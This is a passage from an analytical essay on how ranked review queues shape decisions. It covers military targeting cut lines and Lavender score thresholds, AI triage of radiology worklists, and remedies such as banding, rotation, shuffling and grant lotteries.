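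In this example, doubling the staff produces as many approvals as halving the time per folder, so the number of approvals wouldn't show which an army had done. *Redesigning NATO’s Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, an article from JAPCC, a NATO air-power center, argues that the alliance can't attack hundreds of targets a day and that digitization could raise its capacity more than tenfold without more staff. With ten times as many reviews, the three analysts would have 36 seconds for each, unless software did part of the checking.

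Whether a nomination gets reviewed also depends on the other nominations. If the first 100 are complicated and take ten minutes each, and the rest take four, the analysts finish 210 instead of 240. If they can finish 240 but 20 new nominations enter at the top, the one in 230th place falls to 250th and misses its review, though nothing about it has changed.

The Joint Targeting School (2017) teaches US targeting staff in its student guide that a command should normally ask the intelligence agencies to vet no more than 20 targets within ten working days. At that rate, one command would need 300 working days to get the 600 nominations in the example vetted. Commands should submit their riskiest targets, so the ones they leave out are the least likely to need vetting. If the queue is ordered by value instead, the targets left out may need vetting as much as the ones submitted.

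The guide also bars staff from recording an agency's missing vote as agreement when it doesn't answer in time. They must record that the agency gave no response and tell whoever validates the target. But according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, vetting responses don't restrict a commander's authority to attack, so one can attack a target without this check.

### The cut line

The best-known cutoff in US doctrine comes after validation. The draft joint integrated prioritized target list often contains more targets than forces can attack in the period it covers. The staff who compile it, normally a targeting team in the air operations center, estimate what the available forces can do, and the draft usually gets a "cut line" at that point. Doctrine doesn't name an officer who must set the line.

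The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that the line "simply reflects an estimate of resources available to take action against targets." Forces may attack a target below it and leave one above it. Urgent new targets, changed priorities or the loss of some aircraft can change which targets they attack that day. The U.S. Air Force wants staff to report every target that forces didn't attack, for any reason, to the organization that nominated it, which can then nominate it again.

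Targets on both sides of the cut line have already passed validation, so the line determines which of them get the limited weapons available. In the worked example, the analysts' cutoff determines which nominations get reviewed, and nobody knows whether those below it are lawful. Priority still affects how much work goes into a validated target. The Joint Chiefs reserve the most detailed matching of weapons to targets for those on the nomination and priority lists.

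A cut line can also separate targets that matter only as a group. The Joint Chiefs warn that removing one seemingly isolated target may make an entire list ineffective. If an attack on an air-defense network works only when forces hit three radars, and the third is just below the line, striking the first two may waste the weapons. The Joint Targeting School therefore says that staff may need to specify which targets belong together. Representatives of the air, land and naval commands can also argue for their targets at a coordination meeting, but nobody argues for a nomination in an unread queue.

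### Score thresholds

A capacity cutoff fixes the workload, so whether a nomination is reviewed depends on how many others outrank it. If an army uses a score threshold instead, review depends on the nomination's own score, and the workload varies. Lowering the threshold then produces more nominations without any new evidence.

Lavender, the Israeli system for scoring people in Gaza, is the clearest military example. Human Rights Watch (2024) reports that officers were responsible for setting its threshold, although the military disputes accounts of how they used the system.

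According to Guardian reporting archived by the AI Incident Database, in earlier wars officers discussed each decision to mark a person as a target, and a legal adviser then signed off on it. After October 7, the army came to rely heavily on Lavender to meet commanders' demand for targets. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Report reveals that Israel used AI to identify thousands of targets* quotes an intelligence officer on why the number of people Lavender marked kept changing: "it depends on where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is." The officer added that the army at times used a broader definition, and the machine then marked police officers and civil defense workers.

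The officer's account mixes two changes. Lowering a threshold adds people to the list who resemble known militants less closely, while broadening the definition changes whom the software is meant to find. Both can lengthen the list, and a reviewer who sees only the names couldn't tell that either change had been made.

A hypothetical city of one million people shows the effect a lower threshold can have. It has 30,000 militia members, whose scores follow a bell curve centered on 70, and 970,000 other residents, whose scores follow one centered on 40. Both curves have a standard deviation of 10.

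| Threshold | Members above it | Others above it | Share who are members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 15,000 | 1,300 | 92% |
| 65 | 20,700 | 6,000 | 77% |
| 60 | 25,200 | 22,100 | 53% |

The people added by the last step are much less likely to be militia members than the average person on the list. Of the roughly 20,500 with scores between 60 and 65, only 22 percent belong to the militia. Israeli officers checked a random sample and found that the system had identified 90 percent of its targets correctly. That result would therefore have applied only to the threshold and definition in use at the time, and the army would have needed a new sample if it later lowered the threshold.

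It may also be hard to decide where to set the threshold. Human Rights Watch believes that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, learns from data on people the military already suspects and on a much larger population whose status nobody has confirmed. Without a reliable set of civilians for comparison, officers can't easily tell how many civilians a given threshold will include. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) suggests that users may see Lavender's output as a map layer or network diagram, which the software fills according to preset parameters. These displays don't list people in ranked order, but a threshold would still determine who appears on them.

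### Civilian cutoffs

Public agencies that have too many cases also draw lines, and they treat what falls below them very differently.

For many years, several institutes of the US National Institutes of Health funded research grants down to a payline, a percentile that each institute chose to fit its budget. Outside experts assessed the applications first, so even proposals that missed the payline had been reviewed. Institutes could fund some of these proposals as exceptions, and other applicants could revise theirs and try again. The expert panels also had limited capacity, and typically discussed only about half of the applications at their meetings, chosen by preliminary scores. The rest received written critiques but no final score.

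The US Internal Revenue Service scores tax returns by how likely an audit is to change the tax owed, and staff choose some of the high-scoring returns to audit. A return that nobody selects generally stands as filed, though the agency usually has three years to reconsider. The agency also audits a random sample of returns to keep its scoring formula up to date, so it learns something about returns it would not have chosen by score.

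Asylum applicants have had the opposite experience, because they don't receive protection until their case is decided. In January 2018, with more than 300,000 cases waiting, US Citizenship and Immigration Services began prioritizing new applications over old ones. The agency wanted to discourage people from filing weak claims just to get a work permit during a long wait. New applicants could get an interview within weeks, while people already in the backlog could wait for years. In 2024, the agency assigned some officers to start with the oldest cases instead.

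### Carry-over

A target nomination that isn't reviewed one day may go back on the list the next, but that doesn't guarantee it a review. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026) describes how Israel "banks" targets before a conflict, using AI-enabled databases that track and update thousands of them.

In the worked example, 360 nominations are left over each day. Suppose each day's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, with six nominations at each point. On the first day, the analysts review everything above 60. The next day brings another 240 nominations above 60, which fill the whole shift. If the software ranks by score alone, the leftovers stay behind each day's new high scorers, and after ten days 3,600 are waiting. If only 100 new nominations arrive on the 11th day, about 40 of them score above 60, which leaves the analysts time for about 200 old ones. But so many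 are waiting just below the cutoff that it falls only to about 57.

An ageing rule raises an item's priority the longer it waits. Suppose that each nomination gains ten points a day. One that began with a score of 20 has 100 points by the ninth day and gets its review. But as older nominations accumulate points, new ones need ever higher scores to be reviewed on the day they arrive:

Day 1: 60

Day 2: 65

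Day 5: 80

Day 8: 95

On the ninth day, the analysts spend the whole shift on old nominations, so even a new one with a perfect score has to wait. The rule was meant to be fair to low-ranked nominations, but analysts can no longer use the list to prioritize urgent ones.

The analysts could instead reserve 40 of their 240 reviews for the oldest nominations, much as the asylum agency did with some of its officers. They would still review the 200 highest-scoring new arrivals every day, but no longer those in places 201 to 240. Each day's 400 leftover nominations would take ten days to clear, so those from the 30th day would wait about nine months.

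If 600 nominations arrive each day and reviewers have time for 240, no rule can get them all reviewed. Ageing rules only change which nominations wait, and in targeting, a long wait also makes the evidence less reliable. A command post may move, or a family may move into an abandoned barracks. The U.S. Air Force calls for checks against current intelligence and the no-strike list at each successive level, so a nomination from months ago may need more review time than a new one.

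### When missing review is protection

A patient whose scan sits unread may be harmed by the delay. If an army strikes only approved targets, an unreviewed target isn't struck, and people living near it are safer because the analysts ran out of time. People may still die because of the delay if an unreviewed rocket launcher fires on soldiers or a town. But an army that speeds up its review can't assume, as a hospital usually can, that everyone further down the list will benefit.

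Halving the review time in the worked example moves the cutoff from 240th to 480th place and adds 192 approvals, each of which may expose the people in or around another target to attack. The number of added strikes depends on what else is scarce. A commander with weapons for only 150 strikes a day could already use them all on the original 192 approved targets, so the extra approvals would only widen the choice of targets. If weapons are plentiful, the shortage of analysts limits the destruction.

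Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that such limits have mattered because they restrained armies even where moral and practical reasons for holding back were weak. Shereshevsky gives the example of an AI system that generates 50 lawful targets a day, compared with a human-led process that identifies 100 a year. Over a year, the system would produce 18,250 targets, more than 180 times as many. Destruction on that scale could far exceed what lawmakers expected when they relied on armies to hold back.

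The usual reply is that better technology also removes bad targets. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) reports that supporters of military AI expect it to make operations more accurate and bring them into closer compliance with the law. Shereshevsky accepts that the technology may help armies distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones. Human review can also stop attacks. The Cipher Brief's *Correcting the Record on the IDF and Lethal Targeting*, which concerns Israel's limits on civilian casualties rather than Lavender's scores, criticizes press coverage of those limits for omitting the numerous proposed attacks that commanders canceled or suspended.

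The reply depends on where the extra capacity goes. If nominations below the cutoff can't be struck without review, reviewing one can lead to a strike but can't prevent one. Suppose that one nomination in five is unlawful at every rank, and that a six-minute check catches 90 percent of those while a three-minute check catches 60 percent.

| Use of capacity | Nominations reviewed | Unlawful ones among them | Unlawful ones approved |
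|---|---|---|---|
| Three analysts, six minutes | 240 | 48 | 5 |
| Three analysts, three minutes | 480 | 96 | 38 |
| Six analysts, six minutes, further down the list | 480 | 96 | 10 |
| Six analysts, two separate checks of each | 240 | 48 | 0.5 |

Hiring three more analysts doubles the unlawful approvals if they work further down the list and cuts them by 90 percent if they recheck the top. The last row assumes that the two checks are independent and that both analysts must approve. Faster review is therefore most likely to save civilians when officers use the time to recheck targets that would otherwise be struck. A second check might have caught the error in Minab, where US forces struck a school after analysts apparently missed that it was no longer part of a military base.

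Shereshevsky describes the argument about restraint as theoretical and leaves open whether armies fighting a hated enemy in a city would destroy much less without the software. They might attack every target they could find by hand. U.S. Air Force doctrine may also reduce the number of strikes, though its concern is wasted effort. It tells commanders to rank categories of urgent targets in advance, partly to make forces less likely to strike everything they newly detect.

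Shereshevsky and Shany explore stricter law as one response. Strikes planned with AI support could be presumed illegal if expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed level, or armies could be allowed to use such support only against high-value targets. The second rule would deliberately set a cutoff that used to result from a shortage of analysts. Lawmakers would have to define "high-value," and Shereshevsky warns that either rule could backfire if it gave defenders a reason to place more of their forces among civilians.

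## AI-ordered worklists in radiology and emergency care

Radiologists in many hospitals already work through queues that software reorders. The software, called a triage device, checks scans for signs of an urgent condition such as a stroke so that a radiologist can see suspicious scans sooner. Radiologists interpret scans one at a time, as officers are supposed to review nominations, and later tests often show whether they were right. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) report in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* that the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 87 of these devices, most of which check for a single condition.

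Without triage, radiologists often read scans in order of arrival. A triage device estimates how likely each new scan is to show a given condition and flags those above a threshold. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, a Scottish study, describes a program called qXR that can assess a chest X-ray within 30 seconds after it is taken.

### Flags and reordering

Some devices only mark a suspicious scan, while others also move it up the list. *Advanced machine learning in action* (Arbabshirani, Fornwalt and colleagues, 2018) describes software of the second kind, which for three months changed head scans from "routine" to "stat" (immediate) whenever it detected bleeding inside the skull.

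Bhalla and O'Connor's commentary *Should Artificial Intelligence Tell Radiologists Which Study to Read Next?* (2021) discusses a study by O'Neill and colleagues, who compared alerts with reordering the worklist at a busy hospital practice between 2017 and 2019. The software first flagged suspected bleeding in a pop-up on a side monitor, then with a mark in the worklist. Neither changed how long scans waited. In the third phase, staff used the marks to reorder the list. After adjustment for queue length, flagged scans then waited an average of 12.0 minutes and unflagged ones 15.5. Part of that gap may come from unflagged scans waiting longer than before.

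The saving was largest for scans that doctors had ordered as routine, which would otherwise have had low priority. Ginat (2021), in *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist*, similarly found no significant difference in how soon radiologists opened flagged and unflagged emergency scans.

*Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage* (2024), a larger study of 9,954 head scans at one center, also found that a pop-up saved no time. Reports on scans with bleeding took an average of 147.1 minutes without the software and 149.9 minutes with it.

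A priority number beside a target on a map resembles a flag, because the officer still has to decide what to open next. If officers behave like these radiologists, the number may have little effect on which targets they review first, but a list sorted by priority could have a large effect.

### Time saved by reordering

The time a scan can save by moving up depends on how busy the radiologist is. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms*, built a mathematical model of this for the FDA. In its simplest version, scans arrive at random and one radiologist reads them. If s is the average reading time and ρ is the share of the radiologist's time that reading takes up, the average wait is:

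s × ρ / (1 − ρ)

With ten-minute readings and a radiologist who is busy 80 percent of the time, the average wait before a reading starts is 10 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 40 minutes. At 50 percent, it is 10 minutes, so there is much less waiting time to save.

Now suppose that one scan in ten shows the disease. A typical device flags 95 percent of those and 11 percent of the rest, or 19.4 percent of all scans. If the radiologist drops everything for a flagged scan, flagged scans wait only behind one another. Reading them takes up 15.5 percent of the radiologist's time, so they wait 10 × 0.155 / 0.845 = 1.8 minutes on average. Unflagged scans wait about 49 minutes. For patients with the disease, the average is:

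0.95 × 1.8 + 0.05 × 49 ≈ 4 minutes

The device therefore saves them about 36 minutes on average, but the one in 20 whom it misses waits nine minutes longer than before.

Emergency departments show the same dependence on workload. Their staff decide how urgent each patient is on arrival, and *Triage effectiveness* assessed how well this worked across 463,327 visits to eight departments. It measured how far triage moved urgent patients up the queue and how much waiting it saved them. The time saved also rises with crowding. When the researchers recalculated it as if every department were 90 percent busy, scores fell at the four busiest departments and rose at the other four. An army that compared its ranking software across headquarters without adjusting for workload could be misled in a similar way, because the software would seem to matter more where reviewers were most overloaded.

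Records from the University of Chicago's hospital broadly match the FDA model. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) compared reports on 11,252 chest scans for blood clots in the lungs before and after the hospital introduced a triage device. During working hours, reports on scans with a clot arrived 22 minutes sooner on average, after 47 minutes instead of 69. At nights and weekends, when fewer scans were coming in, they arrived only three minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The model had predicted reductions of 30 minutes during working hours and two minutes at nights and weekends.

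Other things may have changed at the hospital between the two periods, and the researchers discarded about a third of the original scans because their records showed the report finished before the scan. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues cite earlier studies of the same condition with differing results, including one that found a reduction of 12 minutes and another in which a reduction of seven minutes was not significant. The largest change was for clots that doctors weren't looking for. In one study, the median time to a report on those fell from 7,772 minutes (more than five days) to 148 minutes, but another found no significant change.

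The strongest evidence comes from LungIMPACT, a randomized trial of qXR at five English hospital trusts. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, analyzed 93,326 chest X-rays that primary care staff had requested. On randomly chosen days, the software alerted staff to suspicious X-rays so that they could report on those first. The median time to a report fell from 47 hours to 34. But patients with lung cancer waited a median of 44 days for a diagnosis with the alerts and 46 days without them, and the difference was not statistically significant. The time to a CT scan didn't change either.

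Woznitza and colleagues suggest that the hospitals lacked the capacity to act on faster reports. Reordering a queue helps little if patients then wait just as long for the next step. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, staff reported on X-rays immediately and could send patients for a same-day CT scan, which cut the median time to diagnosis from 63 days to 32.

### How a missed case falls behind

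Triage can delay an urgent scan that the software misses. In this example, a radiologist starts reading a new scan every ten minutes. At 9:00, five scans (A to E) are waiting, having arrived ten minutes apart from 8:10 to 8:50. A sixth then arrives, showing a bleed that the software fails to flag. A flagged scan from another patient arrives at 9:05, and another arrives every 20 minutes after that. Other unflagged scans join the back of the queue.

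| Start of reading | Order of arrival | Triage | Triage with a 60-minute limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | A | A | A |
| 9:10 | B | Flagged 1 | Flagged 1 |
| 9:20 | C | B | B |
| 9:30 | D | Flagged 2 | C |
| 9:40 | E | C | D |
| 9:50 | **Missed bleed** | Flagged 3 | E |
| 10:00 | | D | **Missed bleed** |
| 10:10 | | Flagged 4 | Flagged 2 |
| 10:20 | | E | |
| 10:30 | | Flagged 5 | |
| 10:40 | | **Missed bleed** | |

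Triage raises the missed patient's wait from 50 minutes to 100 because five flagged scans move ahead of theirs. The last column adds a maximum wait, which moves any scan that has waited an hour to the front. This cuts the missed patient's wait to 60 minutes but delays cases the software found. B, C, D and E also reach the limit, so the second flagged scan waits 45 minutes instead of five.

Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, tested such a limit in a simulation based on a university hospital in Hamburg. It covered about a million chest X-rays, which software ranked by the urgency of what it detected. These are the waits for a report, in minutes, for patients with a collapsed lung, the most urgent finding:

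| Order | Average | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 80 | 890 |
| Triage that misses 18 percent of collapsed lungs | 36 | 1,178 |
| Triage that misses 5 percent, with more false alarms | 37 | 1,293 |
| Triage that misses 18 percent, with a maximum wait | 39 | 979 |
| Triage that makes no mistakes | 30 | 320 |

More sensitive software missed fewer patients, but it didn't shorten the longest wait, because its extra false alarms meant that more scans could overtake those it did miss. Capping the wait removed most of the increase in the longest wait and added only three minutes to the average wait for patients with a collapsed lung. However, each figure for the longest wait comes from a single patient among roughly 38,000 simulated ones with the condition, so small differences between these figures mean little.

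Patients can also fall behind because no software is installed for their condition. Mastrianni and colleagues modeled a clinic that sees three kinds of stroke. It has one device for blocked arteries and another for subdural bleeding, which collects under the brain's outer covering, but none for subarachnoid bleeding, which occurs in the space around the brain. The researchers ranked subarachnoid bleeding as more urgent than subdural bleeding. The two devices saved time for their target patients but significantly delayed those with subarachnoid bleeding, so less urgent patients overtook more urgent ones. Making the subdural device less accurate reduced this delay, because the device then flagged subarachnoid bleeding by mistake.

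The clinic is simulated, and Mastrianni and colleagues had no hospital data to check it against. But the mechanism doesn't depend on medicine. Targeting software that detected rocket launchers well but command posts badly would push command posts down the queue, even if every officer agreed that command posts mattered more.

These models also assume that radiologists read scans in list order, which they often don't. In *Discretionary Task Ordering* (2018), Ibanez, Clark and colleagues analyzed 2.4 million diagnoses by radiologists who could depart from their assigned order. The radiologists tended to group similar scans and to choose ones they expected to finish quickly. They did this more as they gained experience, although on average it made them slower. If targeting officers do the same, a log that records only the on-screen order will not show the order in which they reviewed the nominations.

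### Whether order changes the reading

Position bias would occur here if a scan's place in the queue affected what the radiologist concluded about it. LungIMPACT comes close to testing this. Staff could see qXR's marks on the X-rays throughout the trial, so the two kinds of day differed only in the alerts that moved suspicious X-rays forward. If moving up made an X-ray look more suspicious, more patients should have received urgent cancer referrals on days with alerts. On those days, 2.8 percent did (1,215 of 42,833), compared with 2.9 percent on other days (1,284 of 44,112). Doctors diagnosed lung cancer in 269 and 289 of these patients, respectively.

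This is good evidence against a large effect of order on radiologists' conclusions, and it favors the individual-review view. Order could still have a smaller effect. Radiologists might have become more suspicious of X-rays that moved up the list and less suspicious of those that moved down, leaving the total about the same. Order may also have added little because the visible marks already showed radiologists the software's assessment. An officer whose screen shows only a ranked list would have to infer the software's assessment from the order, as the fingerprint examiners may have done.

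Some evidence suggests that the software's opinion affects readings. In the study of 9,954 head scans, radiologists found 98.6 percent of bleeds without the pop-ups and 98.9 percent with them, a difference that could be chance. But with the pop-ups they also reported bleeding in more patients who had none, about seven in every 1,000 instead of two. That would happen if a notification made radiologists accept weaker evidence of a bleed. However, it isn't clear from the abstract whether the extra false alarms were on flagged scans, and the two groups of patients came in at different times of year.

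Radiologists would have good reason to treat flagged and unflagged scans differently. With the typical device in the FDA's model, 49 percent of flagged scans show the disease, compared with 0.6 percent of unflagged ones. Suppose that a radiologist sees a faint shadow that is ten times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it. By Bayes' rule, the chance of disease becomes:

Flagged: about 91 percent

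Unflagged: about 6 percent

The same evidence can reasonably lead to different decisions, as with the two equally strong target folders in the steering argument. The difference is not reasonable if the software flagged the first scan because of a shadow that the radiologist then counts again as separate evidence.

Woznitza and colleagues worry that radiologists who keep reviewing flagged scans might become less alert to disease in unflagged ones, or that repeated false alarms might lead them to stop trusting the software. Staff in the trial didn't accept everything qXR suggested, and their reports differed from its findings on 30 percent of X-rays. Experienced colleagues rechecked 26,505 of these disagreements and found nothing that needed action in 81 percent.

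This independence may also have delayed some diagnoses. Of the 558 patients with lung cancer, 53 had an X-ray that the software flagged as abnormal but the radiologist or radiographer called normal. Their median wait for a diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days when both had called the X-ray abnormal. Woznitza and colleagues know of only a few clear mistakes by the radiologist or radiographer, because early cancers can be very hard to see on an X-ray.

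Reading times could show whether radiologists look less closely at scans further down the list, as the fingerprint examiners seem to have done with theirs. Mansuri, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Report Interpretation Times for Radiology Residents*, point out that studies of triage usually measure the time from the end of the scan to the report. Little research has measured how much of that time radiologists spend interpreting the images. A report that arrives 20 minutes sooner could reflect a shorter wait, a faster reading or both.

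### Scans and targets

The findings about waiting apply most directly to target queues, because flagged items overtake missed ones in any queue with limited reviewers. But radiologists eventually read every scan, so a low place delays a patient's reading, whereas a nomination low on a target list may never be reviewed. A low place can harm a patient, but it can protect the people near a target. A maximum wait, like an ageing rule, works only if reviewers can keep up with new arrivals, as the radiologists in these models do.

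Hospitals also find out more about their mistakes than armies do. LungIMPACT followed patients until June 2025 and found 33 with lung cancer whose X-rays both the software and the staff had called normal. An army may never learn that a nomination it rejected was a valid target, and a strike can destroy the evidence about one it approved. Reviewers who don't hear about their errors can't learn how far to trust the software, and researchers can't easily measure whether rank made those errors more common.

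A triage device flags scans that appear to show a disease, and the radiologist then decides whether the disease is present. The flag is evidence relevant to that decision, so it makes sense for the radiologist to give it some weight. An officer checking whether an attack is lawful gets no such evidence from a rank based on the target's value.

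## Banding, rotation and random order

Targeting software can store each nomination's priority rank and set its display position by another rule. For example, it could treat close scores as tied, give each reviewer a different order, or shuffle the list. It could also hide the rank until the officer has decided.

Most of these methods don't stop reviewers from favoring the top of a list. They only keep the same nominations from benefiting every time.

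### Banding

Banding means treating items as tied if their scores differ by less than the measurement error. Psychologists proposed it in 1991 for hiring tests in the United States. Aguinis, Cortina and Goldberg explain that hiring strictly from the highest score down often excludes members of legally protected groups, and that a gap between two applicants' scores may come from test error rather than a difference in ability. Within a band, employers can choose on other grounds, such as the diversity of their workforce.

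The width of a band follows from the size of the error. Suppose that a nomination's score has a standard error of 4 points, which means that repeated scoring of the same nomination would give results with a standard deviation of 4. A comparison of two scores contains both errors. If these are independent, their squares add up:

Standard error of the difference = √(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 points

95 percent band = 1.96 × 5.7 ≈ 11 points

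Two nominations of equal merit would then differ by more than 11 points only one time in 20. If the highest score is 90, the top band runs from 79 to 90.

An unreliable score produces wide bands. A score's reliability is the share of its variance that reflects real differences, and its standard error is the scores' standard deviation times √(1 − reliability). By this formula, a 95 percent band is wider than a standard deviation when reliability is below about 0.87. *Potential Effects of Banding as a Function of Test Reliability* warns that such bands are likely to include a large proportion of the applicants. If the scores of 100 nominations follow a bell curve, the top band holds about 8 of them when reliability is 0.84 and about 29 when it is 0.5. A narrower band would show differences that an army's software can't measure, though the army might prefer one.

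In 1991 the psychologist Frank Schmidt called all banding procedures "fatally flawed logically," because they ignore large differences inside a band but count small ones at its edge. In the example, scores of 90 and 80 are tied, but 80 and 78 are not. Failing to prove a difference at the 95 percent level doesn't show that two items are equal. If nothing else is known about them, a nomination scored 90 is really better than one scored 80 about 96 percent of the time.

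*Evaluating the Logical Critique of Banding* accepts the inconsistency but argues that it isn't fatal, because many common measurement and decision systems share it. An exam with a pass mark separates students who are one point apart and groups others who are 30 points apart. The dispute was still going ten years later, when Campion, Outtz and colleagues (2001) set out the views of proponents, critics and neutral observers in *The controversy over score banding in personnel selection*. Targeting has no counterpart to choosing for diversity within a band, but it does have the same problem with edges.

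### Rotation

A headquarters with several reviewers could rotate nominations among them, as California rotates candidates' names across districts. In this table, four reviewers see four nominations (A to D) in different orders:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | A | B | D | C |
| Reviewer 2 | B | C | A | D |
| Reviewer 3 | C | D | B | A |
| Reviewer 4 | D | A | C | B |

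Each nomination appears once in every position. It also comes directly after each of the others once, which helps if a strong nomination makes the next one look weak. Moving the top nomination to the bottom for each new reviewer would also balance the positions, but three of the four reviewers would see B immediately after A.

Rotation is most useful when several people must agree. Suppose that all four nominations are weak, and that each reviewer passes a weak nomination 50 percent of the time in first place and 30 percent of the time elsewhere. If the reviewers judge independently and all four must approve, the chances of a wrong approval are:

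Same order for everyone: 6.3 percent for A, 0.8 percent for each of the others

Rotated order: 1.4 percent for each

The expected number of wrong approvals per 100 such lists falls from 8.7 to 5.4. Each reviewer still favors the nomination listed first, but that is no longer the same nomination for every reviewer.

However, this takes four reviews of every nomination. If only one officer reviews each, rotation can't balance a single nomination's places in the list. It could still balance the places of target types, so that command posts and rocket launchers come first equally often over a month.

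### Shuffling 60 nominations

A shuffle is easier to organize than a rotation, but it balances the positions of items only on average, not exactly. The software can shuffle the whole list, or keep the bands in order and shuffle only within them.

Suppose 60 nominations have scores spread evenly over 33 points, so that three 11-point bands hold 20 each. One officer spends six minutes on each nomination. Among nominations of equal merit, the chance of approval falls by half a percentage point with each step down the screen. The table shows what happens to the nomination that the machine ranks first.

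| Order | Average wait (minutes) | Longest wait (minutes) | Average advantage over rank 20 (points) | Average advantage over rank 60 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's order | 0 | 0 | 9.5 | 29.5 |
| Shuffled within bands | 57 | 114 | 0 | 20 |
| Fully shuffled | 177 | 354 | 0 | 0 |

Shuffling within bands delays the top-ranked nomination by about an hour. The average wait across the top 20 stays the same because other nominations in the band move up. This shuffle removes the top-ranked nomination's entire advantage over rank 20 but only a third of its advantage over rank 60. Shuffling the full list removes both advantages but delays the top-ranked nomination by nearly three hours.

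The result depends on the shape of the bias. In California's local elections, only the first-listed candidates benefited from ballot order. If first place alone raised the chance of approval, by 12 points, shuffling within bands would cut the top-ranked nomination's average advantage over rank 60 from 12 points to 0.6, and a full shuffle would reduce it only slightly further. An army would therefore need to know how its reviewers respond to position before choosing between the two methods.

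These are averages over many shuffles. On any given day, one nomination still comes first and gets the full benefit. Shuffling reduces the number of mistakes only if it changes how reviewers judge, for example because they know the order carries no information and stop relying on it.

Shuffling within bands also makes the band edges more important. The nominations ranked 20th and 21st fall in different bands but differ by about half a point. In the machine's order, the officer opens them six minutes apart, but after the shuffle the average gap is two hours.

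Shuffling does more harm when the officer runs out of time before finishing the list. If the officer has only three hours, following the machine's order means reviewing the top 30. With a shuffle inside bands, the officer reviews the top 20 and a random half of the middle band. With a full shuffle, chance alone decides which targets are reviewed, and on average half of the top 20 are not.

### Lotteries for research grants

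Several research funders already combine expert scores with a lottery. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, trace the practice to New Zealand's Health Research Council, which adopted it in 2013. The British Academy and the Volkswagen Foundation draw lots among all proposals above a quality threshold. The Swiss National Science Foundation estimates a range of plausible quality for each proposal and sets a provisional funding line. It funds proposals whose whole range is above the line, rejects those whose whole range is below it, and draws lots among the rest, which in effect form a single band around the cutoff.

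Funders have reason to distrust small differences between proposals near the funding cutoff. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, describes an Australian study that estimated that 59 percent of 620 funded grants would sometimes have missed out with different reviewers. Lotteries can also save time, because panels no longer have to argue about which of two similar proposals is better.

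Goldberg and colleagues prove that if a funder knows exactly how scores relate to quality, some fixed choice does at least as well on average as any of these lotteries. But randomizing helps a funder who can't put probabilities on the errors and wants protection against the worst case. Their method, MERIT, computes a lottery for that situation. The proof applies less directly to a target queue because it treats the evaluations as finished, while the display order in a queue can change them.

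Wang's own results show that randomizing can discard useful information. He compared ways of choosing papers for extra places from 10,625 that a computer science conference had rejected. The papers with the highest average review scores later earned more citations than those chosen by lottery, so the scores were still informative below the acceptance line. But this lottery drew from all the rejected papers, while funders usually draw from a narrower group, so the finding counts more against a full shuffle than against a shuffle within bands.

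Lotteries can also be sensitive to small changes in score. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, tested existing designs on data from two conferences and the Swiss foundation. They found that changing one review by one point could change a proposal's chance of selection by more than 0.3. They propose a Clipped Linear Lottery, in which the chance rises linearly from 0 at a lower score to 1 at an upper score. In their example of four candidates for two awards, the chances are 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1.

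Adding a random error to each score before sorting could smooth the boundaries between bands in a similar way, so that no pair of nominations would be tied or separated just because of where a band ended. If that error had a standard deviation of 4 points, nominations half a point apart would swap places about 46 percent of the time, and nominations 11 points apart about 3 percent of the time.

### Sharing exposure by merit

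Researchers in search and recommendation have developed a more general form of random order, called stochastic ranking. They try to match each item's exposure, the chance that people examine it, to its merit.

*Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) gives an example with six job applicants. The three men would suit 80, 79 and 78 percent of employers, and the three women 77, 76 and 75 percent. Ranking them by suitability puts all the men first. Singh and Joachims say the women then get 30 percent less exposure than the men, but their formula for how attention falls with position gives about 45 percent. Either gap is far out of proportion to the three-point difference in average suitability.

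Their solution is to give each item a probability of appearing in each place. A small case shows the idea. People always examine the first place and examine the second half the time. Nomination A has a merit of 0.6 and B a merit of 0.4. If A comes first 80 percent of the time:

Exposure of A = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9

Exposure of B = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6

The exposures then have the same three-to-two ratio as the merits. Exact proportion isn't always possible. If the merits were 0.9 and 0.1, A would deserve nine times as much exposure as B, but even always ranking A first would give it only twice as much.

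For longer lists, Singh and Joachims write the probabilities as a table in which every row and column adds up to 1. A computer finds the most useful table that meets the chosen fairness rule, splits it into a few fixed rankings, and picks one at random for each user. In a nearly identical version of the job example, giving men and women equal average exposure made the ranking only 0.4 percent less useful on a standard measure. The same rule would reduce usefulness much more if the groups really differed. For example, if three applicants suited almost no employers, the rule would still put one of them in roughly every second place.

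In *Equity of Attention*, Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018) reach a similar goal without random draws. Their software keeps a running count of how much attention each item has received and how much it deserved, then moves up the items with the largest shortfall. A limit on lost quality stops it from promoting poor items too far. When all the scores are equal and only the top place gets attention, the method becomes a rotation in which each item comes first once per cycle. When scores fall steeply, the quality limit can leave the original order unchanged.

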